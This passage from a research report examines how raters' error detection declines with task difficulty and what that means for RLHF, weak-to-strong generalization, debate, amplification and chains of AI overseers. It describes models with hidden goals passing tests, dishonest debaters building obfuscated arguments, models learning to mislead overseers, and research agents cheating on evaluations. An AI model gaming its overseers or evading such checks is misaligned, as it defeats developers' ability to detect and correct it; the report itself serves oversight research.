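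Anthis and colleagues showed participants which diagrams were wrong, so they measured reliance rather than error detection. Still, their results give little reason to expect that raters who see a model fail on easy tasks will become especially cautious about its work on hard ones.

Safeguards that work on easy tasks may not help on hard ones. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) had 200 people make decisions of widely varying difficulty with advice from an AI. On easy decisions, explanations of the AI's reasoning made people less likely to accept its mistakes. This benefit disappeared as the decisions got harder, and on the hardest ones explanations may even have increased overreliance. A developer who tested the explanations only on easy decisions would have had no warning of this.

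### Testing above the current difficulty

A developer can get advance notice of a collapse in detection only by testing raters on harder work than they currently do. Suppose the hardest outputs in use take a specialist four hours to check, and this doubles every six months. The developer gives raters test items that take a specialist 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours. If the raters' detection collapses at 12 hours, they will do well on the 8-hour items and badly on the 16-hour ones. The hardest outputs will reach 8 hours, the last level at which the raters were reliable, in six months, and will reach the 12-hour collapse point in about nine and a half months.

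With about 36 wrong outputs at each level, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 50% between neighbouring levels. Each level also needs correct outputs, to measure false alarms. A paired test would need about 52 pairs to show that raters who are right 31% of the time are below chance.

The developer needs to know the right answers to these items, even though the raters can't reliably work them out. Specialists can spend 30 hours establishing an answer, which raters then have one hour to judge. Computer-checked proofs and experiments with known but unpublished results can provide harder items. Where neither exists, the test can't include items beyond the best specialists' competence, so it would give no warning of a collapse in error detection beyond that point.

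The developer should take the wrong outputs from the model the raters are currently checking and replace them after each major round of training. It should also mix these test items with ordinary work so that raters don't take more care over them.

The developer can check whether the test items are realistic by keeping the raters' verdicts and comparing them with what later turns out to be true. The truth may emerge when a program fails in use, another team repeats an experiment, or a mathematician translates a proof into Lean. If raters caught 70% of the errors in the test items but only 30% of the errors discovered later in work of similar difficulty, the test items were too easy.

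This evidence arrives too late to be the only warning. If the truth takes a year to emerge and difficulty doubles every six months, the latest results come from work a quarter as hard as the current work. The developer also has to investigate every output in a random sample of those approved, because errors that cause no visible trouble would otherwise still count as correct approvals.

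## How good a training signal people can supply

A model learns from thousands of ratings, so random mistakes partly cancel out. Developers can therefore use ratings from people who are often wrong. How often the raters can be wrong depends on whether their mistakes follow a pattern and on how much the model already knows.

### Random errors

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) gives the example of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by sight. The official sees the results of many searches, then looks for a rule about appearance and nervousness that fits them. Some results are wrong, because a search can miss hidden goods or incriminate an innocent person whose bag a smuggler has used.

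Suppose each result is right with probability p, independently of the others. A perfect rule will disagree with a share 1 − p of the results. A rule that misjudges a share d of travellers will disagree with a larger share:

(1 − p) + d(2p − 1)

The evidence against the flawed rule is the gap between the two, d(2p − 1). If the rule misjudges 10% of travellers, the gap is 10 percentage points when every result is right, 8 points when 90% are right, and 2 points when 60% are. Random variation in a sample shrinks with the square root of the sample's size, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many results. The number of labels needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(2p − 1)². A developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels at 90% accuracy as with perfect labels, 6 times as many at 70%, 25 times at 60% and 100 times at 55%. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis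 for Learning with Noise* derives a bound with the same inverse-square form.

At 50% accuracy, the labels contain no information about the right rule, so no number of them is enough. Below 50%, they favor the opposite rule. The table applies this to the three invented declines from the first section, treating each comparison as a two-way label with random errors.

| Labels needed, relative to perfect ones | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
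|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual decline to chance | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 21 | 2,500 |
| Cliff | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 156 | No number is enough |
| Decline below chance | 1.2 | 2.4 | 13 | Model learns the opposite | Model learns the opposite |

Even when raters' accuracy declines gradually, the rating time a developer needs rises very steeply as accuracy approaches 50%. A task that perfect raters could teach in 1,000 hours would take the gradually declining raters about 21,000 hours at level 4 and 2.5 million at level 5. Improving the ratings is often more efficient than collecting more of them. If extra time per item raised accuracy from 61% to 73%, the developer would need less than a quarter as many labels, so raters could spend up to four times as long on each without increasing the total hours.

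In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) showed the reversal below 50% in simulations. They trained a model with 780 million parameters on two-choice questions about everyday physics, using labels from three simulated raters. Each rater labelled different questions, and the share of correct labels given below assumes they labelled equal numbers.

| Accuracy of the three raters | Correct labels | Model's accuracy after training |
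|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 63% | 75% |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 50% | 52% |
| 90%, 10%, 10% | 37% | 26% |

Training on correct answers gave 78% accuracy. When 63% of the labels were correct, the model came close to that and was much more accurate than its labels. When 37% were correct, it mostly learned to pick the wrong answer. This reversal was much weaker in a model a third of the size, whose accuracy fell only to 46%.

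### When misses and false alarms differ

Raters who approve or reject single outputs rarely misjudge correct and wrong outputs equally often. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) replaces 2p − 1 with J, which in this report's terms is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. J equals 2p − 1 when the two error rates are equal.

They analysed a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a question and training favours those with above-average rewards. If w is the share of attempts that are wrong, it changes over time as

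dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers become rarer when J is positive and more common when J is negative. When J is zero, the model drifts without learning anything. In their experiments, a small model learning to write Python improved or got worse depending on the sign of J, as the equation predicts.

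Several groups described earlier would provide weak signals by this measure. J was 0.34 for the experts who checked assessments of teaching videos, 0.23 for the programmers who judged assertions, and about zero for ordinary journal reviewers on nine reporting points. Junior researchers with a checklist reached 0.47 on the same points. J also depends on the rater's criterion. A rater with a d′ of 1 has a J of 0.38 with a neutral criterion but only 0.24 when reluctant to object (c = 1).

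Halving J roughly doubles the training needed, whereas under the inverse square it would quadruple it. The two differ because the equation follows the average update and leaves out the random variation between small batches of attempts. Rad and colleagues also predict that, if J is positive, a model trained on noisy rewards will eventually do as well as one trained on accurate rewards, but real training runs end before that point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, lists the scores from one of these experiments. The model scored 20.8 with accurate rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses.

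Some models tolerate far more noise than others. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with accurate rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. The Qwen result probably overstates how much the ratings helped. In another study, completely random rewards raised a related Qwen model's score on the same test by 21 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29. Researchers still disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test questions. A model can improve under bad ratings because of its earlier training, so a small loss from noise doesn't prove that it learned much from the ratings.

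### Errors that follow a pattern

Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but it reinforces errors that raters share. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that made different kinds of mistakes. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. When the checker approved any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write code and then state an arbitrary number. Its accuracy ended below 1%, compared with 86% under an accurate checker. When the checker instead approved any answer containing "Certainly", the model added the word to mostly correct working, and its accuracy levelled off at 64%. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

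The 50% limit is too optimistic for raters who share blind spots. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training with AI judges that were right up to 81% of the time made a model worse, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. If the less accurate judges' errors had been random, they should only have slowed the model's learning.

### How a student can exceed its teacher

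A model can outperform its raters in two ways. If the raters' errors are random, the rule that best fits their labels can be more accurate than the labels, as in the simulation where labels that were 63% correct produced a model that was right 75% of the time. The model may also have knowledge that the raters lack. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses this complementary knowledge to explain how a model with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. The labels mainly specify the task, and the model then applies knowledge that the teacher lacks.

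Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

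If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 60% and recover none of it.

On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Burns and colleagues then also rewarded the student during training for being confident in its own answers when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors.

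Results were worst on the task most like rating, which was predicting which of several chatbot responses people would prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Developers use these predictions as the reward in RLHF, so this result matters more for this question than the better results on language tasks.

More labels did not always help either. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that peak required correct answers. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited labels should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly, whereas unlimited labels with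 random errors lead to the correct rule.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, which is encouraging. But Burns and colleagues give two reasons why human supervisors might be harder to surpass than small models. Future models will have been trained on a great deal of human writing, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's. The GPT-4 models' original training also included human answers to many of these tasks, whereas nobody will have written down examples of superhuman work.

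*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes simple two-layer networks mathematically and finds that weak labels bring out features the strong model had already learned. In this analysis, standard training can also make the model forget features unrelated to the labelled task, though other procedures could probably avoid this. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer, so that training needn't rely on weak labels for those. A classifier trained only on school science questions worked to some degree on other subjects and difficulty levels. If such classifiers become reliable, developers could reserve human ratings for questions the model can't answer, although raters often can't judge those either.

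### Learning hard tasks from easy labels

Instead of using poor labels for hard tasks, a developer can use good labels for easy ones and hope that the model applies what it learns. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on science questions, trivia and mathematics. In one comparison, the easy questions came from the third to fifth grades of American schools and the hard ones from the eighth. In another, they came from high school and college. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data the easy data provided:

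supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

All three scores are on hard questions. The result was usually between 70% and 100% across several models and seven measures of difficulty, though it may begin to decline when the gap between easy and hard is large. Hase and colleagues also found that easy data could be better than hard data when the hard labels were noisier or more expensive. The finding about noise fits the gradual decline, where a developer needs about 17 labels at level 4 to match the information in one label from level 1.

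Recovering a high percentage of the gap can still mean a small improvement. Suppose a model scores 60% on hard questions without extra training, 65% after training on hard data and 64% after training on easy data. Easy data has recovered 80% of the gap but raised the score by only four points. The hard questions were also well within the competence of human experts, and the models' pretraining data probably covered these subjects extensively. In 2024, Zhiqing Sun and colleagues extended the approach by training a reward model on easier mathematics problems and using it to score solutions to harder ones, so both judging and answering generalised to harder problems.

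Newer results are less favourable. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training on only easy or only hard data failed to generalise to other levels of difficulty. It measured difficulty by how models performed, whereas Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures such as school grade. This may explain part of the disagreement, but Hase and colleagues also used one model-based measure, and easy data worked well on that too. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained student models on a stronger model's feedback. Students that practised only on grade-school problems, or only on extremely hard ones, generally did worse than students that practised on a mixture. Easy labels are therefore useful for harder tasks, but a developer who collects only easy labels should expect some loss in performance, which probably grows with the gap in difficulty.

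### Weighting raters by reliability

When raters differ in accuracy, a developer can give the better ones more influence. REALM learns a reliability score, β, for each rater while it trains the model, without using any correct answers. For a question with K possible answers, it assumes that a rater gives answer y with probability

β P(y) + (1 − β)/K

where P(y) is the probability that the model itself gives to y. If a rater's labels keep conflicting with what the model has learned from everyone, their β falls, and their labels then have less effect on training.

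REALM is a training method that looks for differences between raters. A model trained with it on one label per comment identified personal attacks on Wikipedia discussion pages with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. The rater pool suited REALM because Ghiasvand and colleagues had built it from the 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate crowd workers. REALM made almost no difference when trained raters of similar quality labelled emotions in online comments.

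REALM is weakest on two-way labels. With two options, its formula implies that a rater's score, β, should equal 2p − 1, where p is the share of labels the rater gets right. A rater who is right 90% of the time should therefore score 0.8, but in the simulation with one good rater and two bad ones, the good rater scored 0.28. The bad raters, who were right 10% of the time, should have scored −0.8, because their labels would be very informative if reversed. REALM does not allow negative scores, so it ignored those labels.

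The final model still reached 76%, compared with 26% without weighting, but the labels alone can't explain the improvement. Two of the three raters were usually wrong, so the opposite rule fitted more of the labels than the correct one did. The model's prior knowledge must have shifted the weighting toward the good rater. The outcome was also fragile, since a smaller model reached 66% when its reliability scores adjusted quickly but only 41% when they adjusted slowly. A developer without correct answers would have had little way to tell which version to trust.

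REALM also gives each rater one score for the whole task. Someone who is right 95% of the time on easy items and guesses on an equal number of hard ones is right 72.5% of the time overall, so their easy labels get too little weight and their hard labels too much. The misweighting is worst when accuracy collapses suddenly. Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest letting the score vary with the question, but leave that to future work.

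If the developer knew each rater's accuracy, p, at each level of difficulty, the best weight for combining independent binary labels on the same item would be ln(p / (1 − p)). That is 2.9 at 95% accuracy, 1.0 at 73%, 0.4 at 61% and zero at 50%. Weighting therefore suits a gradual decline, because the weights can shrink as the work gets harder, but it helps little after a collapse, when nobody's labels contain much information. If accuracy falls below chance, the best weights are negative, but few developers would reverse their raters' verdicts without strong evidence. Setting these weights requires items with known answers at every level of difficulty, and the raters' errors must be roughly independent.

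### Stopping at a cut-off

A developer can also stop collecting ratings above some level of difficulty and rely on the model to generalise. If error detection collapses at a particular level, the cut-off belongs just below it, but if detection declines gradually, no cut-off is obvious and the choice depends on cost. In the invented example, each unit of information costs more than four times as much at level 4 as at level 3.

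Discarding ratings above a difficulty cut-off matters most when raters fall below chance. In the third invented decline, a model that can distinguish easy work from hard could learn the right rule for levels 1 to 3 and the opposite rule for levels 4 and 5, even though accuracy averages a seemingly usable 63% across all five. Discarding the ratings from levels 4 and 5 would improve the training signal without removing any useful ratings. If the shape of the decline differs between fields, the developer needs a separate cut-off for each.

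The developer has to measure the raters' detection curve to place the cut-off, then find out whether the model generalises beyond it, which is much harder. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that nobody can directly measure how well training transfers to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on it. For example, a developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design better tests. If the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the training may not help, and the developer may have no way to notice.

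According to the paper, researchers could solve the problem by learning enough about generalisation to predict it or by finding better ways to evaluate the hard tasks. In the meantime, they can study the problem on tasks where somebody knows the answers. A developer could train a model on ratings from non-experts, stop at the limit of what they can judge, and have specialists grade the model's work on harder tasks. Completed research could also supply the answers if it is too recent for the model to have read. A good result would be evidence about tasks between the non-experts' limit and the specialists', but it wouldn't guarantee the same success on tasks the specialists can't judge.

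### Replacing ratings with automatic checks

For some tasks, a developer can avoid human ratings altogether by comparing an answer with an answer key, running software tests or checking a proof in Lean. These checks also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and approved no wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.90. An AI judge on the same set rejected 16.2% of correct answers and approved 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

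Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" for "1/2". On general science questions, they recognised only 35–58% of correct answers. Software tests tend to make the more dangerous error of accepting wrong answers. In one audit, an automated attacker found known-wrong patches that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled programming tasks.

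Replacing human ratings makes sense wherever a good check exists, however raters' accuracy declines. It is most valuable where accuracy has collapsed or fallen below chance, because more human ratings can't help there. But the check has to cover the hard tasks, and the developer needs to measure how often it misses errors and flags correct work, using the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

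A small number of accurate checks can sometimes compensate for a much larger number of poor ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented a model that graded itself from collapsing, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully rather than at random. Egashira and colleagues tried alternating their faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every tenth step was enough to turn plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. If the perfect checker were a specialist who needed an hour per output, checking every second step would be very expensive.

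### A ceiling or a cost?

Models have outperformed their supervisors in many experiments, so raters' competence does not strictly limit what a model can do. Labels on easy work have also improved performance on harder work. When raters' errors are random, declining competence raises costs steeply as accuracy approaches 50%, but a developer with enough money can keep training on their labels for some time after the raters have become unreliable.

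There is, however, a hard limit on what a given set of ratings can teach by itself. With random errors, that limit is 50% accuracy. With shared errors, it can come while accuracy is still well above 50%, and hiring more raters doesn't help because they make the same mistakes. Past the limit, improvement has to come from the model's existing knowledge, from generalisation or from an outside check. Recovery was poor on predicting people's preferences, which is a reason to doubt that generalisation will be enough for the judgements RLHF depends on, although the evidence comes from 2023 models and later ones may do better.

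## Chains of overseers and iterative alignment

Developers may not have to judge the most capable AI systems unaided. In iterative alignment, people first align a system they can check. That system helps them align a slightly stronger one, which helps with the next, and so on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a version in which the AI systems also take over the alignment research. Each generation works with human researchers to estimate the chance that its successor is pursuing a hidden goal. The hope is that each generation can do the research its successor requires if the gap between generations stays small.

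### What each step requires

Each step in the chain needs an overseer, either a person, an AI system or a team of both. The overseer has to detect a high share of the errors the next system makes after training, in work as difficult as that system does. Overseers' competence also has to grow as fast as the difficulty of the work. In the invented example below, difficulty is the time a specialist needs to check the work. The difficulty of the hardest work doubles with each generation, while help from the latest aligned system raises the limit of reliable checking by 50%.

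| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest work | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| Limit of reliable checking | 8 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours | 27 hours |

Suppose oversight works for three generations of AI systems, but the fourth generation's work exceeds its overseers' competence. If error detection declines gradually past that limit, the overseers will miss somewhat more errors than before. If it collapses, they will miss most of the errors in the hardest work, and they could not have predicted this from the three earlier successes.

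### Multiplying the steps

Engels and colleagues, who gave AI overseers and their opponents separate Elo scores, used those scores to estimate how often a chain would succeed. A trusted overseer checks a somewhat more capable system, which then becomes the overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. If each extra point of general capability adds one Elo point to both overseers and opponents, their formula can be written as

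P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

where D is the total capability gap, n is the number of equal steps, and A is the overseer's built-in advantage, meaning how far it outscores an opponent of the same general capability. The first two rows below apply the formula to a gap of 400 points. The third is an invented cliff, in which an overseer succeeds 99% of the time against systems up to 150 points more capable and 10% of the time beyond that.

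| | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in advantage | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 400-point advantage | 50% | 58% | 56% | 52% |
| Cliff at 150 points | 10% | 1% | 97% | 96% |

Small steps help only when the task favours the overseer. Without that advantage, an overseer has at best an even chance at each step, however small, so each added step is another chance to fail. With a 400-point advantage, two steps are better than one, but further steps add more risk than they remove. For this gap, two steps are better than one only if an overseer would beat an equally capable opponent at least 73% of the time.

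Step size matters far more if error detection collapses past a threshold than if it declines gradually. Two steps of 200 points both exceed the threshold and almost always fail, while three steps of 133 points stay within the reliable range.

Engels and colleagues also applied their model to their four games, using the fitted slopes and the best number of steps for each. Across a gap of 400 points, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game, 10.0% for finding flaws hidden in code and 9.4% for the escape scenario. The debate figure is barely above the 50% that guessing would give. All four estimates extrapolate beyond the range of models tested, and they would be very different if oversight collapsed there.

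Even the best of these rates is far too low for a safety method. For a chain of ten steps to succeed 99% of the time, each step has to succeed 99.9% of the time. In Elo terms, the overseer would need a lead of about 1,200 points at every step.

Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that steps fail independently. If each of four steps succeeds 85% of the time, the chain succeeds 52% of the time. If all four shared a single cause of failure, they would succeed or fail together, and the chain would succeed 85% of the time. But shared causes also limit what a second overseer can add. If two equally good overseers check each step and miss problems independently, they catch about 98% of problems between them, which raises the four-step success rate from 52% to 91%. If both have the same blind spots, the second adds nothing and the rate stays at 52%.

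Steps can also depend on each other in a way that makes the product too optimistic. A minor flaw missed in a system at one step may make that system a worse overseer at the next. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, so their experiments can't show how often this happens.

### Whether a minimum competence is enough

Some researchers hope that people need only modest competence, because assistance can make up for what they lack. One form of assistance is iterated amplification, which Christiano and Amodei describe as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot perform or judge directly. A team of people and AI assistants splits a hard question into easier ones, answers those and combines the answers. Developers train a system to imitate the team, then use copies of that system as assistants on harder questions.

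Paul Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* explains what this would require of people. The team keeps splitting questions until it reaches basic ones that it can't simplify. Some questions may be "attacks", such as a clever argument that persuades a person to sabotage the project. If the simplest attack is more complex than any basic question, nobody on the team has to face an attack. The team is then harder to mislead than any of its members, and a team made of such teams is even harder to mislead.

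The same reasoning can apply to error detection. Raters would need to be reliable only on the basic questions, so it wouldn't matter whether their performance declined gradually or collapsed on harder ones. But they would need to be very reliable on the basic questions. If an argument splits into 1,000 parts and a rater judges each one correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance of judging all of them correctly is 37%. A majority vote of three raters with independent errors would raise that to 99.7%. Voting wouldn't help with a part that misleads everyone, and Christiano makes the same point about ten copies of a person who all read the same persuasive argument.

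He thought it fairly safe to assume that 100 million randomly generated questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but he would not assume the same of 10³⁰ questions. He estimated that ten people could generate about two million test questions a year. These figures are intuitions, and he expected to find a better definition of complexity than the one they are based on.

Splitting everything into simple parts also makes a team worse at some tasks. A team whose members never see a whole sentence will translate badly, because a translator's skill can't be divided into small explicit questions. Christiano accepts such losses if enough of these limited people, working together, could still reason their way to anything important. The question of "universality" is whether they could. His *Towards formalizing universality* states that the prospects of both amplification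 and debate seem to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that he has seen no concrete version of the plan in which all the parts work at once. He thinks Christiano's answers to some objections make other difficulties worse.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, ask how good a person has to be to judge a debate between two AI systems. They expect debate to amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument they couldn't have thought of, and who changes their mind when shown a bias, will reach better answers than they would alone, but one who accepts claims that suit their prejudices will reward debaters for exploiting those prejudices. Debate would then work for judges above some threshold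 of ability and fail below it.

This would be a cliff in the judge's ability rather than in the difficulty of the task. Irving and Askell present the threshold only as an intuition. They add that the range between success and failure could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges often fall short. The AI experiments described earlier offer weak support for a threshold, since the weakest judge did worse with debate than without it when it had the same information as the debaters.

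Irving and Askell propose measuring the threshold by having people debate questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not. In one of their informal trials, on theoretical computer science, the judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater did not correct the misunderstanding because they had not noticed it. In a second debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. A judge's apparent competence can therefore depend on the rules of the debate.

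### Obfuscated arguments

A judge can be competent at every step of an argument and still be unable to find the error in it. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, whose conclusion both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could locate the mistake.

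Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test can prove that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater argues that it has none by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without finding a factor, which is impractical for a number this size. The dishonest debater can then split each range repeatedly.

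Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work in practice, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find. But for all the physics questions they studied, they could construct obfuscated arguments that looked much like honest ones.

The dishonest debater builds such an argument by supporting a false claim with two subclaims, chosen so that each is about equally likely to be the false one. Splitting every subclaim the same way, for ten rounds in all, gives 1,024 parts. If only one is false, a judge with time to check 20 parts at random has a 2% chance of finding it. With 128 parts the chance would be 16%, and with 20 parts it would be 100%. Detection therefore declines gradually as the argument grows, even though the judge can check any single part perfectly.

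A judge who rejected every long argument would also reject many correct ones. When a dishonest debater claims that a long, correct argument must contain an error somewhere, the judge faces almost the same situation as when an honest debater says this about a flawed one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believe that many important decisions lack such an argument, and that the problem limits amplification as well as debate.

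The most developed reply is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, without having to find the false one. The prover earns a reward by picking a probability that is wrong and stating whether it is too high or too low. If one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 99% chance of being true. The prover then has little to gain, because almost any subclaim it picks will be true and the estimate will be off by only one percentage point.

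Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, avoid losing to a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority. A proof in which every line has to be right is much less stable. To avoid approving wrong answers, the method also rejects correct ones that only unstable arguments support.

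This doesn't remove the difficulty Barnes and Christiano described, because some correct answers may have no stable argument. The method could also require a lot of computation, since the proven bound for the estimator includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three co-authors found and fixed for the July 2026 version. The proof guarantees that good strategies exist, but experiments are still needed to show that training finds them.

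### When AI systems do the alignment research

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that a chain can fail even if none of the AI systems is trying to sabotage it. Some research tasks have no clear standard of success, and people's judgement of them is systematically flawed, so their approval doesn't show that the work is correct. One such task is deciding what a test of honesty shows about a model's behaviour in situations too dangerous to test. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment a mistake might be discovered only after a developer has deployed a dangerous system.

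The paper predicts that errors in AI-generated research will be harder to catch than those in human research, partly because of training for approval and partly because some will be mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being studied that it is in a test.

Correct studies can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a model passes ten independent tests for hidden goals. A safe model always passes, and a model with hidden goals passes each test half the time. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the model has hidden goals is now about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on the same mistaken assumption, which would let any model pass, that figure rises to about 9%. AI researchers with the same training are likely to share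 assumptions, and reviewers may not recognise them.

Splitting the safety assessment into smaller questions helps only if people can judge those questions better than the whole. One such question might be how much an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model reveals about the next large one, and experts could easily disagree on the answer. Someone then has to combine the answers, whose uncertainties are correlated. The paper argues that existing forms of debate and amplification don't handle this well. Prover-estimator debate does let the estimator describe how the subclaims in a round depend on each other, but that is also why the computation it needs grows so quickly with the number of subclaims.

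Evidence from problems that researchers can already measure is more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on reducing ten problems, including deception, flattery and invented facts, in models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes and kept improving their scores on three to five tests per problem. A separate program scored the results, and the agents never saw the test questions.

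On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers on seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150.

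In a test of one step of a chain, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. A weaker system did help to align a stronger one, but the gap in capability was very small. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's score on the same audit that measured success.

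The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because existing tests, rather than people's opinions, determine whether a method works. People still have to judge whether the tests measure the right thing, which is the kind of judgement questioned in the first paper. The choice of tests mattered, because methods the agents developed against a single test did not generalise well. An AI monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), most of it rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. That figure is a minimum because it excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

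The models have been poor at predicting which safety proposals experts prefer, which is a reason to doubt that they can yet replace human judgement in research without such tests.

### What a developer should do under each shape

If detection declines gradually, the developer can trade off the number of steps in the chain against the capability gap at each step. They can measure how often overseers succeed at several gaps, multiply the success rates across the steps of each possible chain, and choose the number of steps with the highest product. They can also add more checking at each step, preferably by overseers with different training. If overseers don't reliably beat systems of equal capability, the developer should improve the checking method before adding any steps.

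If detection collapses at a certain gap, the developer should keep the gap at every step well below that size. In the example of a cliff at 150 points, four steps succeed slightly less often than three. But if the cliff were at 120 points, three steps would succeed only 0.1% of the time and four would succeed 96% of the time. Adding a fourth step therefore protects against overestimating the cliff's position, with only a slight loss of reliability if the estimate is right. The developer also has to locate the cliff again for each generation.

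If overseers judge less accurately than chance, smaller steps or larger panels will not fix the chain while the same features keep misleading them. Each generation of models would learn to produce work that misleads its overseer, then help judge the next generation. The developer should stop rewarding models for those approvals and continue the chain only on work with an outside check, such as a computer-checked proof or an experiment with a clear result.

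If error detection declines differently in different kinds of work, the developer should measure and extend the chain separately for each kind. AI systems could already research failures that good tests can measure, while people keep control of the tests and of the overall safety assessment. Success in one area shouldn't count as evidence that the chain works in another. If a safe deployment depends on five kinds of judgement, and overseers are 99% reliable on four of them but 60% reliable on the fifth, the assessment is about 58% reliable if the errors are independent. Improving the first four could raise that to 60% at most.
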